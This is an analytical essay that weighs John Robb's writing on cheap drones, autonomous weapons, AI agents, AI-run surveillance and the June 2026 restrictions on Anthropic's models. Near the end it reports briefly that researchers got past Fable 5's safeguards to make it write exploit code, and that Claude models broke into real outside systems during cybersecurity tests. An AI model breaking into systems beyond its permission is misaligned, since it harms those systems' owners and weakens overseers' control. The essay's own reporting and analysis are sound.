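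Other accounts support the general picture better than the exact totals. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* calls drones the backbone of Iran's pressure on its neighbours. Vox's *How Iran’s cheap drones are changing warfare* reports damage to oil and gas sites in three Gulf states and a rapid fall in American stocks of interceptor missiles. Wise adds that Iran had destroyed advanced American radars by the second week. About a fifth of the world's LNG passed through the strait before the war, so Robb's "majority" can only refer to the Gulf's exports. A Kuwaiti fighter reportedly shot down three American F-15s by mistake, so drones did not cause every American loss.

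Iran did not deter the war, which is the obvious objection to Robb's argument. He replies that the attackers did not believe Iran could close the strait, and would probably have held back if they had. This is plausible, but no one can test it until a similar crisis occurs.

Iran had the same kind of drones in the June 2025 war, but they achieved very little. Frantzman wrote in *The Spectator* that Iran's advances in drone warfare had "come to naught". In 2025 the drones had to cross more than 1,000 kilometres to reach Israel, while in 2026 many of their targets were ships and energy plants just across the Gulf. Robb lists closeness to critical systems as a condition, but this condition undermines his nuclear comparison, because a nuclear missile can threaten an enemy from almost anywhere. A country with no oil route or similar target nearby would gain much less from Iran's method.

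Gaps in the defences also explain some of Iran's success. Missile Matters' *The Nature of the Long-Range Drone* says that Iran's drones should be fairly easy to defeat because they are slow, predictable and not very stealthy, but that the Gulf states had built their defences mainly against ballistic missiles. RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran’s Drones Carries Warnings for the UK* notes a reported shortage of warning and counter-drone equipment at the site in Kuwait where six Americans died. Governments can fix such gaps, though buying enough equipment takes time.

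### Drone hedgehogs

By July 2026, Robb had turned deterrence into a wider military theory. *Drone Hedgehogs* compares Ukraine and Iran to a hedgehog, an old type of defence made up of scattered strongholds that support one another. Drones slow invaders and protect the launch sites, which tunnels and dispersal protect from bombing. Factories produce simple weapons in large numbers and improve them later. Long-range drones and missiles, the hedgehog's quills, then hit the enemy's economy every day, forcing the enemy to accept heavy losses or give up. Robb thinks Vladimir Putin chose to accept the losses and Donald Trump chose to withdraw.

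Robb puts Ukraine's production at about 7 million drones a year and Iran's at 80,000 to 120,000. Nine months earlier, in *Autonomous Weapons* (Robb, 2025), he wrote that Ukraine was using 10,000 drones a month. The newer production figure works out to about 583,000 a month, 58 times as many. Ukraine's government reported making about 2 million drones in 2024, so the newer figure is plausible and the older one was probably out of date. Robb gives no source for Iran's figure. The two countries' totals are also hard to compare, because most of Ukraine's drones are small and short-range while Iran's fly much further.

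Drones also help the attacker. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* describes Russian drones attacking the roads into Kostiantynivka, Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad, three cities that Ukraine held at the time. The drones made the roads dangerous without Russia having to occupy them, and Ukrainian forces hung nets over some of the roads for protection. This reverses Robb's first layer of defence, because the larger army is using drones to cut off the smaller one.

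### The American turn to autonomy

In *Embracing Autonomy* (April 2026), Robb writes that in 2016 he worked on a concept paper about autonomous warfare for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officer. The paper covered how such wars would work and what they would require in command, training and weapons development. He says that officials weakened it through endless revisions. Some thought it was science fiction, some feared offending generals with expensive weapons to protect, and many disliked the word "autonomy". He believes the paper still started the conversations that later changed policy.

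This account of the paper and its influence comes only from Robb. The Pentagon was also less hostile to the idea than he suggests. It issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, and in 2016 its science board recommended using autonomy more widely.

Robb argues that failure in Iran finally changed the military's orientation, in Boyd's sense. He compares the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's $225 million in fiscal 2026 with the $54.6 billion requested for 2027, an increase of about 24,000%. His arithmetic is correct, but he cites no budget document for either figure, and Congress can change a request. An office's budget can also jump because the Pentagon moves existing programmes into it.

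The timing also makes Robb's explanation doubtful. The Pentagon normally prepares a budget over many months, and it submitted this one about six weeks after the war began. It was also already using the kind of weapon Robb says it resisted. CFR's *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* reports that the first American attacks included LUCAS, a cheap attack drone the United States had copied from Iran's Shahed-136. The war may have made the request larger or easier to defend, but the change had begun before it.

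### The role of AI in these weapons

Much of Robb's evidence concerns cheap weapons more than AI. In *Autonomous Weapons*, he set a high standard for autonomy: a weapon should navigate by itself, get past defences to find a suitable target, and carry out orders given in ordinary language while adapting to events. He expected this to need three AIs, including a language model that ran a complete OODA loop. He called the drones then in use only semi-autonomous.

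By that standard, Spider Web was not an autonomous attack. Free autopilot software kept the drones stable when the phone connection lagged, and human pilots steered them. CSIS thinks AI probably helped the pilots aim at weak points on the aircraft, but notes that no one has publicly confirmed that any drone attacked by itself. Choussat (2026) writes that, a year later, people still flew most small drones by radio or fibre-optic cable and left only the last part of the attack to AI.

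Long-range Shaheds need even less AI, because they can fly to coordinates that their crews enter before launch. *Drone Hedgehogs* also counts ballistic missiles as drones, although Germany was firing ballistic missiles in 1944. This broad definition makes autonomy seem more important to Iran's success than it was. Iran could still have closed the strait if none of its missile crews or drone pilots had used AI.

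AI may matter more in future attacks by small groups. Choussat argues that the technology for fully autonomous drones is ready, or nearly ready, for attackers who are willing to kill civilians indiscriminately. An army needs drones that can tell its enemies from its own troops. A terrorist group may not care about that distinction, so it could use autonomous drones before a responsible army would.

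### Who gains from drones

Some scholars doubt that drones have revolutionised war. The political scientist Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued in *International Security* in 2022 that drones remained vulnerable to air defences and electronic warfare, and that armies needed considerable skill and support to use them well. FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) notes that Israel and later the United States had used drones to find air defences since the 1970s, decades before Azerbaijan's drone videos from its war with Armenia drew wide attention.

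More recent work counters that using these weapons in large numbers has changed their nature. CFR describes an era of "precise mass", in which armies use large numbers of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* similarly calls the mass use of expendable drones a new paradigm. Both make a good case about scale, because an air defence that can stop ten drones may run out of missiles against a thousand.

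But greater scale does not necessarily favour the weaker side. Azerbaijan, Russia, Israel and the United States have all used drones effectively against weaker opponents. FPRI describes American and Israeli drones hunting Iran's air defences and missile launchers. Robb's theory of open source warfare predicts that insurgents will copy each other's successful weapons, but LUCAS shows that a rich country can also copy a poor country's.

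Small groups have gained less than states, although *Brave New War* presented small groups as the main threat. Robb's best recent examples are Ukraine and Iran, two large countries with arms industries and intelligence services. Even Ukraine needed a year and a half to prepare Spider Web. According to Small Wars Journal, a non-state group would find such an operation "quite difficult", although these groups can increasingly launch many drones at once.

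Both countries also depend on China for chips, motors and batteries, as Robb acknowledges. He says China's industry will sell to anyone, even to both sides in a war, and makes a thousand times as many drones as America's does. If so, China may have more leverage than any of its customers. Its government could restrict exports of a few components, or supply one side more generously. Ryan describes Beijing as "quietly arming" Iran, which suggests that politics as well as commerce affects whom China supplies.

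### Software agents and the new middle class

Robb applies the same idea of leverage to civilian work. In *The AI Middle* (February 2026), he writes that millions of people are building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for them. His example is the man who repairs his pellet stove. The repairer gave an agent his annotated manuals and let it search repair forums and check part prices on eBay, Amazon and sellers' websites. The agent helps him diagnose a fault, find the instructions and quote a reasonable price. Robb calls this superempowerment, the term he once used for guerrillas with cheap weapons.

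Robb thinks such agents are too personal for a large company to package and sell. As they become more autonomous, they could work as employees, teammates or coaches and earn money for the people who trained them. He hopes they will support a new middle class, as home ownership supported the old one.

The example shows how an agent can help a skilled worker, but Robb gives no figures for the repairer's time or income. If competing repairers build similar agents, customers may receive much of the benefit through lower prices. An agent may also hold its value less well than a house, because a better general model could soon do the same job with little training. A repairer who relies on a company's model does not fully own the agent, since the company can raise the model's price or withdraw it. By May 2026, Robb himself feared that a few wealthy people would own most of the world's AI workers.

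### Robb's changing forecasts

Robb's hopes for agents depend on AI progress, and his view of that progress has changed sharply. In *An Economic Singularity* (October 2025), he described slowing progress and companion AIs that lasted only hours. He estimated that AI was writing about 20% of the code for the next generation of models, and he thought a technological singularity, in which AI improves itself ever faster, was unlikely in the short to medium term.

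He still thought AI could transform the economy. He cited a paper by MIT and Harvard economists that starts from Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because finding, negotiating with and monitoring outside suppliers is costly. If AI agents make those tasks very cheap, people may need companies much less. Robb feared a more severe event, an "economic singularity" that would change who produces and receives wealth faster than society could respond.

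In June 2026, Robb wrote of "rapid improvements" and gave his figure of 16 hours of unsupervised work. That figure measures the length of a task, while his claim about companions concerns how long a companion stays coherent, so the figure doesn't directly reverse the claim. Robb doesn't say how he arrived at 16 hours. The best-known measure of this kind, from the research group METR, is how long a human expert would need for a task that the AI completes half the time. If his figure comes from there, it does not mean that an AI reliably works alone for 16 hours.

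He was justified in changing his mind about the pace of progress. By December 2026, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories. It had also helped to settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. These achievements do not resolve his doubt about companions, because a model can finish a long, well-defined task without staying coherent through years of conversation.

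The faster progress creates a problem for his argument about weaker sides. In October 2025, he expected AI to become a commodity, with older and open models good enough for autonomous weapons. By June 2026, he was calling Americans who were especially skilled with frontier AIs "national assets". He wrote that if the United States could lock in their lead, the gap with the rest of the world would quickly widen.

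Both views can be right, for different uses. The best models with downloadable weights are some months behind the leading ones. That lag would matter little to a stove repairer or a militia that wants a drone to recognise a truck, but it could matter a great deal in cyberwarfare. According to Robb, the American government had concluded that the newest models could exploit software flaws in attacks of up to 32 steps. A country with early access to such models could find and repair flaws in its own software before a weaker enemy could use them.

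## The Long Night: AI as a means of control by states and corporations

A government or company that controls the best AI can use it against its own people as well as foreign enemies. Robb calls the worst outcome the Long Night, which he defines in *The Long Night Returns* (2025) as "a sameness of thought and approach" that an AI-run surveillance network imposes on everyone. A politically dominant group, connected online, supports the network and uses it to crush dissent until only one orthodoxy remains. Robb expects such a society to collapse eventually because its orthodoxy ignores history and experience. In Boyd's terms, the society can no longer correct its orientation.

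### From banned accounts to AI minders

In January 2021 the main social media platforms banned Donald Trump while he was still president. Robb told the magazine City Journal that year that the greatest danger to democracy came from "networked corporations", and that the bans had shown they controlled the political system. He expected no backlash because many people had applauded the bans, the companies could threaten to let Trump back on, and a company that could remove a president could remove anyone.

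The backlash came anyway. Florida and Texas passed laws against such bans in 2021, Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and reinstated Trump, and Trump won the 2024 election. Robb now says that Musk only delayed the Long Night.

In *John Robb on Hyper-networked Tribes, Digital Sovereignty, Digital Identity, Digital Rights*, an October 2021 interview on the security website OODA Loop, Robb said that technology companies had built a "surveillance state in a box" for commercial reasons. He said a state could use it to punish dissenters without prison camps by disconnecting them from online services, which would deprive them of most of their income and social life. He thought China's companies served their government in this, while American companies would be closer to partners of theirs.

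By December 2025 he was calling the system a "surveillance-state-as-a-service", after software that customers rent over the internet. He expects it to develop in three stages:

1. **Censorship.** AI analyses every recorded conversation and image on every platform, and soon does so in real time for the whole population.
2. **Orthodox AIs.** Developers train AIs to hold approved views and to discourage or block unauthorised conversations. This affects everyone who uses a social AI. An AI that tutors children would shape their characters.
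3. **AI minders.** An AI monitors each person, predicts their behaviour, scores them for threat and deviation, and punishes infractions. Punishments range from being unemployable to losing public services or facing the police.

Robb said on the podcast Trust Revolution that companies had already built every component through normal product development, and that the only thing missing was "the political will or the political mistake to turn it on".

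### Two meanings of alignment

Robb calls the second stage "alignment", by which he usually means conformity, whether of people, companies or AIs. AI researchers use the word for making a system do what its designers or users intend. An AI that reliably blocked forbidden opinions for a censor would be well aligned in the researchers' sense, and it is what Robb fears. Developers could use the same training methods to stop a model lying or to stop it criticising a government, so progress on technical alignment could make Robb's second stage easier.

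China shows that the second stage is feasible. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots commonly avoid questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. But China was already a one-party state with a censored internet. For Robb's forecast for the West to come true, monitoring must also become cheap, a dominant coalition must want conformity, control of platforms and models must be enough to impose it, and the result must be very hard to reverse.

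### The cost and accuracy of monitoring

Robb compares the surveillance state he describes with East Germany's secret police, the Stasi. In 1989, the Stasi had a large network of informants and about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 residents. At that ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million staff.

AI needs far fewer people. As an illustration, suppose that 250 million people each write and say 20,000 tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one), and that a cheap language model reads a million tokens for $0.10:

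250,000,000 × 20,000 × $0.10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $500,000 a day

This is about $180 million a year, which many governments could afford, so cost is no longer a serious obstacle to reading everyone's messages. Recording and transcribing speech, analysing video and acting on the results would add to this cost, perhaps many times over.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. Suppose that a classifier, a program that sorts people into suspects and everyone else, is wrong 1% of the time, and that 10,000 of the 250 million people are real targets:

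| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 9,900 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 2,499,900 | 247,490,100 |

The classifier wrongly flags about 2.5 million people. Only about one in 250 of those flagged is a real target, so an agency hunting terrorists would have to do much more work to find them. A second check with the same error rate would cut the number wrongly flagged to about 25,000, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's. Two programs reading the same messages would probably make some of the same mistakes.

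In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, Jon Penney and Bruce Schneier argue that the chilling effects of surveillance, which make people censor themselves, "are the point". They quote Oracle's Larry Ellison: "Citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting." Citizen Lab's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) summarises Penney and Schneier's fear that AI surveillance will damage social progress, which is close to Robb's fear of stagnation.

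In the illustration, errors need not weaken the chilling effect. If the targets are dissenters, someone who conforms has a 1% chance of being flagged and a dissenter 99%, so conforming is still much safer, even though nearly everyone on the list is innocent. The errors would matter to the state if they became so common that obedience protected no one, or if they fell on people it needed. The 2.5 million would include soldiers, officials and the state's own supporters, who would have reason to resist if they lost their jobs. False alarms may therefore limit how harshly an AI minder can punish people more than how widely it can watch them.

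### Who wants conformity

Robb mainly blames the European Union and the blue network of the American left. He says the EU uses speech laws and access to its market to silence opposition to failed policies. He considers its methods cruder than those used in the United States around 2020, when platforms blacklisted people or hid their posts without telling them.

Robb's examples need qualification. He says police arrest 30 people a day for "offensive speech" in the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020. The Times counted about 12,000 such arrests in 2023, which is close to his figure, but the laws involved also cover threats and indecent messages. The EU did fine X €120 million (about $140 million) in December 2025. Robb says it wanted to force X to open its data and so expose further violations. X's restrictions on researchers' access to data were one ground for the fine. The other two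 were misleading blue check marks and a poor archive of advertisements, so X was not fined for failing to remove posts.

In *Hollow State End Game* (June 2026), Robb presents Britain as a hollow state in its last stage, turning to tyranny because it has lost its legitimacy. He says the government suppressed news and data about assaults by immigrants, so discussion moved to social networks and helped create a new nationalist tribe. His example is a 12-year-old girl in Dundee who appeared in a viral video holding axes. Police arrested her on weapons charges, and many people assumed she had been attacking immigrants. By Robb's account, a year later a court convicted the man who filmed her, along with his sister, of assaulting the girl and her sister.

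The convictions weaken the example, because the state Robb accuses of hiding the truth also prosecuted the adults. British law restricts reporting on active criminal cases and on children involved in them, which could explain some of the limited coverage. The case involved no AI, so it offers little support for his prediction of an AI-run tyranny.

The American right has also pressed for conformity. After the murder of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, online campaigns pushed employers to dismiss people over posts about him, and the State Department revoked several foreigners' visas for similar comments. In July 2025, Trump had signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models should not favour. The order covers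 only federal purchases, but a company that sells the same model to everyone may change it for all its customers. The order also lets officials judge what is neutral, though supporters can argue that neutrality is the opposite of an orthodoxy.

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance but insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose. It then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) places this step before the export controls of that June. A Republican administration applied the pressure and a company resisted, the reverse of what Robb's account would predict. Robb does not blame only the left, since he lists pro-Israel networks among those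 that want more censorship. But his argument would be stronger if he expected any coalition in power to be tempted by these tools.

His electoral forecast has done better so far. In December 2025 he predicted that divisions in the red network would lead to a harsh midterm election for Republicans. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. This was a fairly safe prediction because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and its success is little evidence of what Democrats will do with AI. Robb's later predictions are still untested. He expects a heavy Republican defeat in 2028, and says that in 2029 the blue network will use regulation of X, Tesla and SpaceX to push Musk out of X.

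### Lock-in and open models

Robb thinks the Long Night would be hard to escape because it would become part of the infrastructure. After 2021, a new owner changed Twitter's rules within weeks of taking over, which gives some reason to doubt this. Robb could reply that an AI-run system would identify and disconnect its opponents before they could organise. This is plausible in a country whose government already controls the courts, the press and large companies. But if power still changes hands, the people who build the system must expect their opponents to control it one day.

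Models with downloadable weights make the second stage harder to enforce. Once people have copied a model, its developer cannot recall the copies or change the views they express. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that answered political questions the original avoided. The Record reported in November 2026 that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap and worked well. It was describing a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who wanted to bar these models from federal contract work.

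Open models offer less protection on social networks, where the platform can still see and remove what people post. A police force can also download an open model and use it to read those posts. On Trust Revolution, Robb doubted that encryption or decentralised networks could stop the Long Night. He advised people to build AI agents they control locally, so companies could not take their data and use it to compete against them.

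### Digital rights and data ownership

Robb (2021) proposed a more collective remedy in *Making Big Data Work for Us*, his testimony to the US Senate. He compared technology companies to feudal lords who own all the land, and wanted people to own the data they produce, as farmers had come to own their fields. They would pool this data and license it to companies that train AIs, in return for royalties or services.

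He also proposed digital rights that would define what people may say online, when a platform may ban them or hide their posts, and how quickly it must explain its decision and settle disputes. A digital identity would let people exercise these rights. *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators, adds that competing data brokers would manage the pools and have a legal duty to act in their members' interests. A new regulator would oversee the brokers. Robb preferred this to European privacy law, which he thought destroyed valuable data and would make Europe poorer.

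The rights are the stronger part of the plan, and the EU has already adopted similar ones. It fined X under the Digital Services Act, which also requires platforms to tell users why they removed or hid a post and to handle complaints. Robb cites the act only as a tool of the Long Night.

Data ownership would do less to prevent oppression. People could earn money from their data, but a government could still order a broker to hand it over. The brokers would hold in one place much of what an AI minder would need. Robb would keep anonymity as an option, but the digital identity he proposes would normally require a government document, and a government could use that identity to disconnect someone from every service at once. On Trust Revolution, he described data ownership as a missed opportunity.

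### The June 2026 restrictions

In *Locking Down Autonomy*, Robb turned from control of speech to control of access to AI. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a few trusted cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

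Robb describes this sequence correctly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order, and the trade publication Capacity supports his figure of about 100 organisations that later regained access to Mythos 5. But on 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls, he also reported that Fable 5 was still under negotiation and that all its users would have to submit identification. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the model would return worldwide the next day, and set no identification requirement. According to Gizmodo, the company did plan to ask some users for identification, but for an age check it had been preparing since before the order.

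The government's reasons are less clear than Robb suggests. He says it concluded that the models could find and exploit software flaws at a "torrential pace". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same code. One of these was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer known for releasing its models' weights, so blocking Fable 5 could not keep this particular ability from America's enemies.

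Robb argues that the restrictions had less to do with security than with keeping the benefits of AI in the hands of "incumbent elites". He says that AI executives exaggerated the danger to get the government to limit competition, especially from open models, and that they also wanted its help against Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American ones.

Some of Anthropic's conduct fits this. It supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases. After the order, it promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and began drafting an industry standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Large companies can usually meet such standards more easily than new competitors. The arrangement also resembles the partnership between corporations and government that Robb predicted in 2021.

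But this order hurt an incumbent by keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. Anthropic objected that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by the leading developers. A warning can also be true even if it serves a company's interests. Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts is both a warning and an advertisement. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, which is harder to dismiss as marketing. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour reckless. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their own models.

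The lockdown was also brief. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, five months after the order. Robb's claim about unequal access is better supported, because Mythos 5 went first to government-approved organisations.

The dispute's outcome supports Robb's fear of orthodox AIs better than his theory about incumbents. In just over two weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It accepted that the classifier would also block more harmless requests in order to miss fewer attacks. It had already begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse. Anthropic was trying to stop hacking, and it tells users when it has blocked a request. But a company under political pressure could use the same method to block a subject for all its users without telling them.

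### AI workers and the Roman Republic

Companies could also gain power by owning the AIs that replace human workers. In *The Fall of the Republic* (May 2026), Robb compares these AIs to the slaves who flooded into Rome after its victory in the Second Punic War. Wealthy Romans used the slaves to work large estates and drove citizen farmers off the land. Those farmers had been Rome's soldiers, so the state had to recruit landless men instead. These recruits became more loyal to rich generals than to the Republic, and civil wars followed. Robb expects billions of AI workers, mostly owned by a few wealthy people, to produce a "grim hellscape". Three months earlier, in *The AI Middle*, he had hoped that ordinary people would own valuable agents.

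The comparison suggests that people could lose political power without censorship if the state and the rich no longer needed their work or military service. But Robb relies on Appian and Plutarch, and some modern historians doubt that slave estates displaced farmers on the scale those ancient writers describe. AI is also much easier to copy than a slave was to acquire. If open models stay only months behind the best ones, owning the data centres that run AI may matter more than owning the models.
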